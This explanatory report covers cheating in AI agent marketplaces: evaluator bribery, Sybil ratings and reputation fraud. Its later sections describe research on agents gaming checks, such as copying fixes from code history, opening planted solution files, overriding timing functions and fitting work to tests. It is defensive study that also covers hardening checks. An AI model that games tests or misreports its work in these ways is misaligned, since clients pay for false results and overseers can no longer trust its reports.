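Bribery is affordable even on small jobs. In the $20 bug-fix example, honest work earns the operator $10 on average. A shortcut costs 50 cents and always gets paid if the evaluator cooperates, so the operator can offer a bribe of up to $9.50 and still earn at least as much as from honest work. An evaluator who normally earns $1 per job may find that tempting. If the chance of being caught and losing the deposit is 10%, the deposit must exceed $95 to make a $9.50 bribe a bad deal for the evaluator. An evaluator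 with a hundred jobs in progress could also take a hundred bribes against the same deposit.

There is little evidence that this happens. The survey counts collusion to drain escrow among its more speculative attacks, and the only direct support it lists is two documents describing the Virtuals and ERC-8183 designs. But the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring. One participant in the *ERC-8183* thread noted that if one party uses two addresses to act as both provider and evaluator, the job ends normally as Completed and the client gets nothing. A reputation system based on the public record would count that job as a success.

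A contract can require that the two addresses differ, but it can't verify that they belong to different people. To address this, another participant's team in the thread has built a version on a test network that chooses the evaluator at random from those who have put up a deposit. A larger deposit raises the chance of being chosen, and newcomers have to wait about 24 hours.

Drawing the evaluator at random makes collusion harder, but less so if the draw happens before the provider submits its work. In a test run that the team described, the system chose the evaluator earlier, when the client funded the job. An operator with 10% of the deposits could do honest work whenever the evaluator was a stranger, and submit an empty file on the one job in ten that it would evaluate itself. Its average profit would rise from $10 to $11 per job. If the system chose the evaluator after the work came in,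 the operator would have to submit without knowing who would evaluate the work, and submitting empty files every time would earn an average of only $2 per job. Choosing three evaluators and going by the majority would reduce the operator's chance of controlling the verdict from 10% to about 2.8%.

The survey recommends measures including deposits, randomly chosen committees and monitoring for evaluators with unusual approval rates. Monitoring would probably catch an evaluator that approves everything, but not one that judges strangers fairly and cheats only for its owner.

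Clients can cheat too, by acting as their own evaluator and rejecting good work. Selecting evaluators at random makes this much less likely to succeed, because clients no longer choose who judges their jobs. The random system's developer considers the attack closed, but a client could still put up a deposit under another name and sometimes be drawn for its own job.

A client that evaluates the work it pays for may be more tempted to reject good work than to approve bad work, because it needs no accomplice and can always claim to be dissatisfied. A client can also undervalue good work by mistake. In Liu and colleagues' simulated market, the paying agents underpaid some adequate work partly because they judged quality poorly. Providers with enough other work to choose from can protect themselves by declining jobs in which the client is the evaluator.

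Participants in the thread also suggested an independent arbitrator to review challenged verdicts. A companion proposal, ERC-8210, would compensate victims from money the responsible party had locked up in advance. Either would give an honest client or provider a way to seek redress, but someone would again have to decide who was right.

### Challenges, deposits and appeals

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a system in which anyone can challenge a result and whoever turns out to be wrong pays. UMA already works this way for questions with a fixed set of answers. Shi and Joo want to extend this approach to any task where someone can demonstrate a mistake afterwards.

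The worker puts up a deposit and submits the result with supporting evidence. For a set time, anyone can challenge the result by putting up a deposit and explaining what is wrong. If nobody does, the result stands and the worker gets the deposit back. After a challenge, the network chooses one or more verifiers, who also have deposits at risk. Anyone can then challenge their ruling, which brings in new verifiers, and this continues until a ruling goes unchallenged.

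The deposits are meant to satisfy the condition

B > F / P,

where B is the deposit, F is the cost of demonstrating an error and P is the estimated probability that there is one. If checking a bug fix costs $1 and 10% of fixes are bad, the deposit has to be more than $10. With a deposit of $20, a challenger earns 0.10 × $20 − $1 = $1 on average for each fix it checks.

Shi and Joo conclude that correct work is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. They assume that everyone tries to maximise expected earnings, that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost, and that the condition above holds for workers, challengers and verifiers.

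The argument has a gap because P stands for two probabilities that can be very different. When Shi and Joo calculate what a challenger earns, P is the probability that the work is wrong. When they calculate what a cheating worker loses, P is the probability that someone challenges wrong work. If all workers are honest, the first probability is zero, and no deposit is large enough to satisfy the condition. Challengers then lose $1 on every check and give up, so a worker can cheat without being caught. Perfect honesty is therefore unstable if challengers are paid only for catching wrong work, which is the verifier's dilemma again.

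The system can still keep cheating low. Challengers break even when the share of bad work is F/B, which is 5% with a $20 deposit and 1% with a $100 deposit. A larger deposit helps, whereas the larger fine in the earlier example did not, because the deposit goes to the person who finds the error. Shi and Joo also suggest paying some challengers to investigate even when they don't expect a profit. Checking would then continue when bad work is rarer than F/B, but someone has to fund it, and it is in effect an ordinary audit.

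Small jobs need much larger deposits relative to their pay. Checking a $1 job may well cost $1, and keeping cheating at 5% would then take a $20 deposit.

The assumption that someone can demonstrate every error is reasonable for a bug fix, where a challenger only has to produce an input that gives the wrong result. It is doubtful for the blog post about agent marketplaces, because two competent readers could disagree about whether it is well researched. Shi and Joo accept that the system must be limited to tasks whose errors are practical to demonstrate. But errors would be hard to demonstrate in some of their own examples, such as choosing a good set of software tools for another agent.

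Challengers may need to put down deposits too, because otherwise false challenges would cost nothing and honest workers could face large numbers of them, as curl did with junk reports. But these deposits also discourage valid challenges when the ruling is hard to predict. If checking costs $1 and a successful challenger receives the worker's $20 deposit, a challenger who risks $5 needs a 24% chance of winning to break even, while one who risks $20 needs 52.5%.

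Shi and Joo also assume that correct work carries no risk, which is true only if the verifiers recognise it. The AI judges that Sun and colleagues tested often failed to approve good answers. If such a judge rejected an honest worker's correct answer under this system, the worker would lose the deposit as well as the fee.

If the whole deposit goes to the successful challenger, a dishonest worker can also keep its deposit by challenging itself. When it sees that someone is about to challenge its work, it can challenge first from a second account, lose the dispute on purpose and collect the deposit. Destroying half of every lost deposit would make this expensive, but would also halve the reward for honest challengers, raising the break-even share of bad work in the $20 example from 5% to about 10%.

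Appeals help only if the later verifiers are better or more independent than the earlier ones. Shi and Joo recognise this and ask for verifiers with different perspectives, but they also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that more verifiers make the system safer. Kohli's nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, which is a reason to doubt that rule. An appeal can also end because the losing side has run out of money for deposits, and the last ruling then stands even if it is wrong.

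*Operator* is a design with no experiments, so the best available test is probably the system it builds on. In the Ukraine minerals bet, the first answer was backed by a deposit and somebody challenged it in time, but the token holders still voted for the wrong answer.

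## False identities and bought reputations

Small jobs can't support large deposits, so markets often rely on reputation instead. The earlier bug-fix calculation assumed that the operator had nothing to lose after payment, but an operator with a good record could lose the future work that the record brings in.

Suppose an established agent gets the full $20 for a bug fix, while a new account gets $10 for each of its first ten jobs. An honest agent whose fixes pass 90% of the time would earn $90 less over those ten jobs than it would with an established account. The shortcut earned $1.50 more per job than honest work, so it becomes unprofitable if the operator loses its record more than once in every 60 uses.

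This works only if the operator can't avoid losing the $90. If new accounts were paid full price from the start, an operator caught cheating could just open another for a few cents. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this trick, called whitewashing, and the usual response, which is to distrust newcomers until they "pay their dues". Honest newcomers then lose the same $90 as a returning cheat.

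An operator can also run copies of one agent under a hundred accounts. A client who catches one cheating can't tell that the other 99 belong to the same operator, so the operator loses only a hundredth of its business. The accounts can also praise each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities, which vouch for one another until it looks like a popular and well-reviewed supplier. Accounts that one party controls but passes off as independent are called *Sybil identities*. If a fake rating costs less than a cent, an operator can buy a record for pennies instead of earning it through the ten cheap jobs.

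Finally, an operator can sell its account. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the standard behind the register of agent identities mentioned earlier, each identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The buyer gets a record of somebody else's work and can run a much cheaper model behind it. The blockchain records the transfer, but the seller can avoid this by giving the buyer the account's private key, which works like a password. But the chance to sell also gives an operator that plans to leave the market a reason to keep its record clean until it finds a buyer.

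### Ratings on three blockchains

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries for agents. The first gives each agent an identity and points to a file that describes its services. The second collects ratings from clients, and the third records independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning a job. In the first draft, an agent had to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the job. In the version now in use, any account that doesn't own or operate an agent can rate it, without having to show that it ever hired the agent.

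Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch of the registries (29 January 2026 on Ethereum and about 3 February on the other two) to 13 May 2026. The third registry was not yet running on any of these chains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
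| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they gave | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On Base and BNB Smart Chain, then, most rated agents have no rating left once the flagged reviewers are removed.

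One rating is often enough to change an agent's standing. The registry's summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. One agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but an operator could still add several perfect scores. An agent with n ratings needs n(t − m)/(100 − t) more ratings of 100 to raise its average from m to t. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more to reach 90, which costs about half a cent on Base, and the median rated agent on each blockchain needed just one.

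The standard's designers know that a plain average is easy to manipulate, so they expect users to choose which reviewers to count. Users would need a way to rate the reviewers, and none exists yet. Proof of payment doesn't currently help. Fewer than 1% of ratings on any of the three blockchains came with it, and on Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of those, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. The registry doesn't verify the proof, so a reviewer can enter anything. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment. That alone would help only a little, because an operator can pay its own agent from another account and lose only the transaction fee.

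### Tracing who funded the reviewers

A new blockchain account usually needs currency to pay fees before it can post a rating. Xiong and colleagues found the account that first funded each reviewer, then traced that account's funding back in the same way. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source, including sources shared across blockchains.

A shared funding source does not prove deceit. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding that came from programs, but cryptocurrency exchanges usually pay customers from ordinary accounts, so strangers who use the same exchange could end up in one group. A company might also openly run twenty accounts that test agents and report their results.

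On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged shares of reviewers and ratings depend heavily on one group of 20 reviewers funded by a single source. The group wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and nearly three quarters of those ratings were exactly 70. If the group were legitimate, the flagged share of reviewers would fall from 59% to 33%, and flagged reviewers' share of ratings would fall from 96% to 22%. The share of agents left without ratings would fall less, from 78% to no lower than 71%, because the group rated so few agents.

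Scattered errors in the flagging would matter more for that last figure, since an agent needs only one genuine reviewer to keep a rating. If an agent has four flagged reviewers, each with an independent 10% chance of being genuine, there is a 34% chance that at least one is. The 86.8% for Base could therefore be far from the true value even if most of the flags are correct.

The method also misses some Sybil identities, because an operator can fund each account from a different exchange or through a program. Xiong and colleagues found 80 reviewers on Base that one operator had funded through a program. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 reviewers made no transactions afterwards. Missed identities would make the true figures higher.

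Much of the flagged activity doesn't look like an attempt to promote particular agents. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, 98.5% of the rated agents with no registration file had flagged ratings, though nobody would have much reason to promote such agents. The study shows that these ratings are nearly useless to a client, but not that any client lost money by trusting them. There may not be much to steal yet, since the median agent on Base with traceable income had received about 70 cents.

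### Cashing in a good name

Real customers tend to inflate their ratings, and even genuine ratings may not keep an agent honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose clients trust it with more money as its score improves and its record gets longer. A better reputation therefore gives the agent more future income to lose, but also more to gain from one final fraud.

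In each period, the agent can work honestly and earn a fee, which is a share f of the money entrusted to it. Or it can steal a share θ of that money and start again with a poor reputation. A dollar earned one period later is worth β dollars now, where β is between 0 and 1. For each dollar entrusted, working honestly forever is worth f + βf + β²f + …, which adds up to f/(1 − β). If reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation makes fraud *more* tempting when

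θ > f / (1 − β),

and less tempting when θ is below that value.

In the standard example, the fee is 6% and the agent can steal 70%. If β is 0.9, honest work is worth 60 cents per dollar entrusted, less than the 70 cents the agent could steal. Suppose also that starting again costs $50 and the new account earns almost nothing.

| Money entrusted per period | Value of staying honest | Value of one fraud, after restarting |
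|---|---|---|
| $100 | $60 | $20 |
| $500 | $300 | $300 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $650 |

The cost of restarting keeps the small agent honest but not the large one, so a client who picks the agent with the best record may get the one with the most reason to cheat. If β is 0.95 instead, honest work is worth $1.20 per dollar entrusted, and fraud doesn't pay at any size. Gatta and colleagues note that β is higher when clients arrive more often. It is probably lower for an operator that expects a newer model to make its agent obsolete within months.

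These values are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the model on data from a real agent market. When Gatta and colleagues let reputations change faster, the simple pattern began to fail. They also found that a cheat isn't always better off taking a new name. A damaged account still has its long history, and fraud was generally attractive in more situations when the agent could keep that account than when it had to start over.

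The condition is easier to meet for small jobs paid through escrow, because the agent never holds the client's money. In the bug-fix example, honest work earns $10 and the shortcut earns $11.50. If the operator would lose its record for cheating, it would stay honest even if it cared very little about the future. But the client may never discover the cheating, so that loss is far from certain.

AI agents can also take on far more work at short notice than a person can. Suppose an agent normally does one bug fix per period and β is 0.95. Its future honest work is worth $200. If its reputation lets it accept 20 jobs at once and submit shortcuts for all of them before anyone complains, it earns $230 on average.

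### Limiting how much trust a group can receive

One way to prevent such a final fraud is to limit how much clients can have at risk with an agent at any moment. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that does this even when the agent has thousands of accounts.

Each account extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to other accounts. If a client trusts agent A with $30, and A trusts agent B with $20, the client can pay B up to $20 through that chain. A $20 payment reserves $20 of trust on both links, so nobody else can use it. If the client rates the work as good, the system frees the reserved trust and adds $20 of direct trust from the client to B. A bad rating removes the reserved trust permanently. If the client doesn't respond in time, the system frees the trust and adds nothing.

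Suppose honest accounts have extended $20 of trust in total to accounts that a cheat controls. The cheat can create 10,000 more accounts and have them extend millions of dollars of trust to one another, but every payment from an honest client still has to cross a link from an honest account to one of the cheat's, and those links are worth $20 in total. Honest clients therefore can't have more than $20 at risk with the whole group at one time.

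Zhang and colleagues proved this limit and tested it with up to 10,000 false accounts. The amount at risk stayed the same. Under two simpler rules, which added up ratings or payments from all accounts, it grew 10,000-fold. The test confirms that the software follows the proof, but the comparison with the simpler rules is less informative because the researchers designed those rules so that the amount at risk would grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

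The limit caps the loss at any one moment, not the total loss over time. If a client doesn't notice a fake fix and rates it as good, the cheat gains another $20 of trust. AgentValve pays the agent immediately without checking the work, so it can limit the damage from false accepts but can't detect them. A malicious buyer can also use unfair bad ratings to destroy trust between honest accounts, but how much it can destroy is limited by what the buyer has paid to honest agents and by the length of the chains.

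Honest newcomers pay for this protection. A new agent gets its first trust from one of several accounts the system's founders chose as trustworthy, and pays a non-refundable fee equal to that trust. To accept a $20 bug fix, it pays $20, the average profit from two honest jobs. A cheat who pays the same fee and submits one fake fix loses 50 cents overall if the client notices. Either would have to pay $200 to take ten such jobs at once.

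Established agents may also struggle to get paid. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links from real Ethereum transactions, then tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each. In 44 cases, the two accounts didn't have enough trust between them by any route. Limits on the length and number of routes blocked others, and even the loosest limits let through only half of the payments. In simulated networks with many more links, nearly all payments went through when the software could split them across two routes, so the problem may shrink as the market grows. Approving a simple payment costs 4 to 21 cents, a lot for a one-dollar job.

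A newer proposal, *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), charges newcomers no fee and rates agents using past x402 payments. An agent gets credit with a buyer only from customers who have also paid that buyer's existing providers. Sybil identities can't earn this credit just by paying each other, because they must also spend money with those providers. In tests based on 66 million payments, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a common method that counts shared customers. The ratings also correctly predicted the next new provider for 23.6% of buyers, versus 3.7% for a simple count of each provider's customers. But they measure where customers go, not whether the work was good, and a newcomer that shares no customers with the buyer's usual providers gets no rating.

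*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends the more direct remedy of tying each agent to a person and letting others see which agents belong to the same person. Renaming or copying an agent would then achieve little, and newcomers would not have to buy trust. But the market would be closed to anonymous operators, and somebody would have to check identities. A cheat could still pay other people to register agents under their own names.

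## Making a check harder to game

A client who expects agents to look for weaknesses in a check can look for them before any money is at stake. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, describes in *Quality Assurance* how it examines a task before using it. Normally, someone other than the task's author has to attempt it with the same resources as an agent. If there is already evidence that the task is fair, the author can instead submit several solutions, ideally an invalid one, a partly correct one and the best one available, and confirm that each gets the right score.

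For the checkout bug, the client could run the tests on the unrepaired software, a patch with a special rule for "save10", and a real repair. If the patch with the special rule passes, the tests aren't good enough yet. This takes a few minutes. A full trial by an outside programmer would cost more than a $20 job, so it makes sense only for a check that the client will use many times.

### Say what the tests leave out

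Clients often want things that their tests don't measure, and writing those things down helps less than one might hope. In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), two coding agents had to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a package of code that other programs can use. The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" rather than a demonstration page, but the 222 tests could only work by clicking through such a page.

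In six runs, agents without access to the tests wrote real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 tests. In 12 other runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked, and 11 of those runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of the 11, the agent had built at least one of four main features into the demonstration page and left the library's version unused or missing. One agent delivered no library and still passed 221 tests.

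Six of the 12 runs included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The problem appeared in two of those six runs and in five of the six without the warning. The warning may have helped, but the two groups' instructions also differed in other ways.

A stated requirement, such as using a particular library, needs its own check. Ma and colleagues switched off a feature in the library and ran the tests again. In one project, 12 of the 29 tests for that feature then failed, so the page was using the library. In another, all 29 still passed, which suggests the page was not using the library for that feature. The extra run takes almost no resources, but the client has to think of it and spend time preparing it. Requirements that are too vague to check, such as "well-organised code", mostly give a client an excuse to reject good work.

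### Keep the answers out of reach

An agent that works on the machine where the tests later run can tamper with them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, prevented this by running the tests in a separate workspace and copying over only the files that the job required. They tried it on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of jobs that agents do by typing commands. When they told Claude Opus 5 to cheat and gave it published tricks, it succeeded in 95% of attempts before the separation and 18% after. Its pass rate when working honestly stayed about the same (93% before and 94% after), so the main drawback of this defence seems to be the extra computing for a second workspace.

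It is harder to be sure an agent can't find the answer somewhere. Luo and colleagues repaired three benchmark tasks and let agents try them again.

In the first case, an agent had copied the official fix from the code's history. The researchers removed the history from the agents' copy of the code. The old trick then failed, and new attempts passed without cheating. The fix's identifier also appeared in a settings file, but the testing software ignored that entry, so deleting only that entry would have changed nothing.

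The second task was to reconstruct a model of an industrial robot. Three AI models had each found a published description online, at different addresses. Blocking those addresses would have left others open, so the researchers cut off the internet. No AI model reached the description after that, but the task became much harder. Each AI model had three new attempts, and the only successful one was by Claude Fable 5.

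In the third, the researchers closed off the code's history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere on the machine. The repair looked complete because repeating the recorded trick failed, but in one of seven new attempts, the agent found the copy. The researchers deleted it and ran eight more attempts, four with each of two models. None reached the test, and one passed honestly. This is only mild reassurance, because if agents still had a one-in-seven chance of finding the test, eight attempts in a row would all miss it 29% of the time.

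A marketplace client has less control than a benchmark's maintainers because the agent usually runs on the operator's computers. The client can leave the tests and answers out of what it sends, but it usually can't stop the agent from looking for them online. Where the client can block internet access, doing so also cuts an honest agent off from manuals and software it may need.

### Hold tests back and replace them

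Separating the workspaces does little to prevent cheating if the agent can read the tests. After the separation, Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully in 30% of attempts when it had neither published tricks nor the test code, and in 96% when it could read the code.

The client can therefore show the agent a few tests as examples and base payment on hidden ones. The fake compiler in SpecBench, which failed every hidden test, would then have earned nothing.

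Hidden tests become less effective when a client reuses them, because agents can record what passed. Suppose the client has 40 tests and draws ten at random for each submission. An agent that has prepared answers for 20 of the 40 has a 0.02% chance of knowing all ten. If it has prepared for 36, the chance is 30%, so the client should replace tests well before most of them are known. For the checkout bug, a program could generate new baskets and discount codes every time and calculate the correct totals. For most other work, someone has to write the replacements, and a stock of 40 costs about four times as much as a set of ten.

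Holding back tests also makes honest work less complete. If payment had required passing all 222 tests in Ma and colleagues' experiment, none of the six runs without access to the tests would have earned anything, even though each produced a real library. A client might reasonably accept a lower score or pay in proportion to it. The client should also make sure that every hidden test follows from the instructions. Otherwise it will reject work for missing a requirement nobody mentioned.

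Secret tests also make it easier for a dishonest client to cheat, because the provider can't see why its work failed. The client could publish a hash of the tests before work starts and reveal the tests after the verdict. The provider could then confirm that the client had not changed them, but the client would need new tests for the next job.

### Limit attempts and feedback

Suppose a check accepts 5% of bad submissions and each try is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* bad submissions passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% after three tries, 40% after ten and 95% after 60.

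If a job pays $20 and each try costs 50 cents, a try brings in $1 on average, so the agent profits by continuing. It needs 20 tries on average to succeed, which cost $10 and leave a profit of $10, as much as honest work earned in the bug-fix example. A limit of three tries cuts the average profit to about $1.43.

More attempts can also lower the quality of accepted work when nobody is cheating. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. Let *a* be the chance that a try is both right and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. After *N* tries, the chance that the job has ended with correct work is

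(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

More tries push the chance that the check accepts at least one of them toward 1, but they can't improve the share of accepted work that is right.

Suppose an agent gets 20% of the easier half of its jobs right, but only 1% of the harder half. The check accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers on the easier jobs are then right, compared with about 15% of those on the harder jobs.

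| Tries allowed | Jobs paid for | Share of paid jobs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 32% |
| 3 | 35% | 34% |
| 10 | 68% | 40% |
| 60 | 99% | 51% |

When an agent can retry failed jobs, the easier ones pass early, so later acceptances increasingly come from jobs it can't do. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern when models made repeated attempts at programming problems with imperfect tests. When wrong answers were penalized, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

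Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-mark mathematics answers that an automatic check had accepted. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one pass and one failure. The experts rejected 28% of the accepted answers to problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two AI models re-marked the last group and rejected only 24% and 13%, so a client who relied on an AI judge would probably underestimate how often the check accepts wrong answers.

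A strict limit hurts honest agents whose good work fails by chance. If honest work passes 90% of the time and rejections are random, a second try raises its pass rate to 99% and the shortcut's from 5% to just under 10%. After that, extra tries mostly help the shortcut. The client could instead charge 50 cents for each resubmission. That would remove the shortcut's profit on every try after the first and cost the honest agent an average of five cents a job. Either rule fails if the operator can resubmit from another account, or if it has a copy of the check and can practise in private.

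How easily an agent can game a check depends on the feedback it gets as well as the number of tries. In one Terminal Bench run that Luo and colleagues describe, the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent made up a number, put it into a calculation and got a result that began with those six characters, and the result passed. Telling agents only whether they passed would prevent some of this, but an honest agent that failed would then have to guess what went wrong, which takes longer, and the client may lose a nearly finished job.

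### Look at how the agent worked

A record of the agent's actions can reveal cheating that the finished work doesn't show, such as opening a file of answers. But someone has to read the record, and an AI judge can misread it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposed avoiding that by planting loopholes that software can monitor.

In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni applied the idea to 89 programming and command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put a folder called "admin" containing the task's solution and tests on the agent's machine, and a small program logged every access to those files. Five models tried all the tasks under several instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted solution or tests.

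| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solution or test files | Told not to read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 7% | 16% |

Naming the forbidden files worked well for most models, but a client can only name loopholes it knows about. The general warning is more realistic for a client to give, and it roughly halved the rate for four models but did not help with Gemini. GLM-5.2 found a gap even in the most specific rule, reasoning that a ban on reading the files might still allow it to run them.

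The first column probably overstates dishonesty. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only describes the folder's contents, so an agent could read the files without breaking any rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

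In another sense, the rates are a minimum, because the software detects only cheating that uses the planted loopholes. Four of the models also took two other tests of cheating. They cheated in 78% to 100% of cases on one and at most 2% on the other, so a low rate with one kind of bait is weak evidence of how a model will behave with another.

The 2,225 runs cost about $2,500, or $1.12 each. A marketplace could mix a few such jobs in with real ones, as it might with known-answer questions, but it would need a log that the operator can't edit, which in practice means running the agent on a machine the marketplace controls. Many operators would object, since the log might reveal their methods. The marketplace would also have to vary the bait, because operators would soon tell their agents to stay out of any folder called "admin". And it would sometimes reject an honest agent that had only been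 looking around.

### Combine checks that fail for different reasons

If two checks each accept 5% of bad work and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% gets past both. An agent that made sixty bad submissions would then have a 14% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with 95% if there were only one check. But AI judges are rarely that independent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight judges.

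Combining different kinds of evidence makes a check harder to game. For the bug fix, hidden tests show what the software does, while a log shows whether the agent opened the answers. If an agent writes a special rule for "save10", the log would show nothing wrong, but the code would fail a test with "save20". An agent that steals the hidden tests could pass them all, but the log would show that it opened them.

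Requiring work to pass two checks means that more good work is rejected. If each check independently rejects 10% of good work, the two together reject 19%. The client can save money by running the cheap check first and the expensive one only on work that passes, but honest agents then wait longer for every payment.

### Let an AI attack the check first

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the search for weaknesses in checks. They first asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks. The models could read the task description but not the check's code, and they managed to cheat on 323 tasks (16%). Zeng and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, later reported 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both papers report 3,632 successful cheating runs, so the difference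 probably comes from how they counted tasks. Because the models were told to cheat, these figures measure how weak the checks are, not how dishonest the models are.

The researchers then set up a loop to repair the checks.

1. One AI, the "hacker", gets up to three attempts to pass the check without doing the job.
2. If it succeeds, a second AI, the "fixer", studies the attack and changes the check to block it.
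3. A third AI, the "solver", attempts the job honestly. The change stays only if the honest work passes.
4. The hacker attacks the new version, and the loop continues until it fails or reaches ten rounds.

One test used KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. The check measured speed with a clock function that the agent's program could replace with one that always returned zero. One hacking agent slowed down the comparison program, so its own program appeared 93,862 times faster.

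The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, as both the hacker and the fixer, then tested the repaired check against stronger attackers. With 15 published tricks to copy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 62% to 0% and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 44% to 0%. Without the tricks, their rates fell from 76% and 61%, respectively, to 0%.

This was a fairly easy test for the repaired check. The attackers couldn't read its code, and the researchers scored the same set of attacks against each version, so none were adapted to the repairs. Zeng and colleagues later hardened KernelBench with a newer version of the loop and let attackers read the code. Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 81% of attempts, down from 98%.

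The KernelBench experiment also showed why the solver matters. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single stored solution. The final check blocked every attack but also rejected every honest attempt by both stronger models, because the stored solution didn't use a method that most honest programs need. After another AI repair relaxed two of the defences, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's passed.

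On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, where the solver was a real AI, the gains were smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at gaming the checks fell from 50% to 39% with published tricks, and from 39% to 17% without them. Its honest pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some tasks may be impossible to check this way. One required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the check gave the same result for an ordinary deletion.

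Zeng and colleagues added the separate workspace and tested each repair against known honest solutions and a new attempt. They ran up to 15 rounds with GPT-5.6 Luna and used Claude Opus 5 as one of the attackers. The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rates on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| State of the check | Honest attempts | Cheating, code hidden | Cheating, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
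| Separate workspace only | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| After 2 rounds | 93% | 18% | 77% |
| After 5 rounds | 92% | 13% | 73% |
| After 15 rounds | 91% | 12% | 63% |
| After 15 rounds, repairs not tested on honest work | 71% | 8% | 58% |

Most of the improvement with hidden code came in the first few rounds. Skipping the tests on honest work made cheating slightly harder but lowered the share of honest work that passed by 20 percentage points, which is a bad trade for almost any client. Even the best version is vulnerable to an attacker that can read it, so a hardened check still has to be kept secret.

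Zhong and colleagues estimate that they spent about $5,000 on AI models for the whole project, or about $28 for each of the roughly 177 tasks, not counting the cost of computers. This includes their experiments, so a client would pay less, but it is still a lot for a $20 job. The KernelBench run also took about a day. A marketplace could spread the cost by hardening the software that runs everyone's tests. On KernelBench, the final check for one task consisted of defences that the loop had developed on 13 other tasks.

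### What a formal proof can settle

A formal proof can cover every case, while a test checks only a few. The client writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and the agent supplies the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker then verifies every step of the proof. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks proof checking above tests, physical experiments and a model's opinion, because the verdict follows fixed logical rules rather than anyone's judgement.

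For the checkout bug, the specification might require that, for every basket and every code, the total is the same whether the code is typed in upper or lower case. The special rule for "save10" would fail this requirement. But software that ignored all discount codes would meet it, so the client would also have to specify that valid codes reduce the total, by how much, and what happens to expired ones.

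The same gap exists in serious projects. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and proved it correct. One main theorem, which Lean (2026) reproduces, is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for data up to a size limit. On its own, that theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged and saved no space.

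kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the compression program by a Claude agent. In more than 105 million automated trials, it found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is impressive for software of this kind. It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part that opens archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and the other was in the underlying software that runs all Lean programs.

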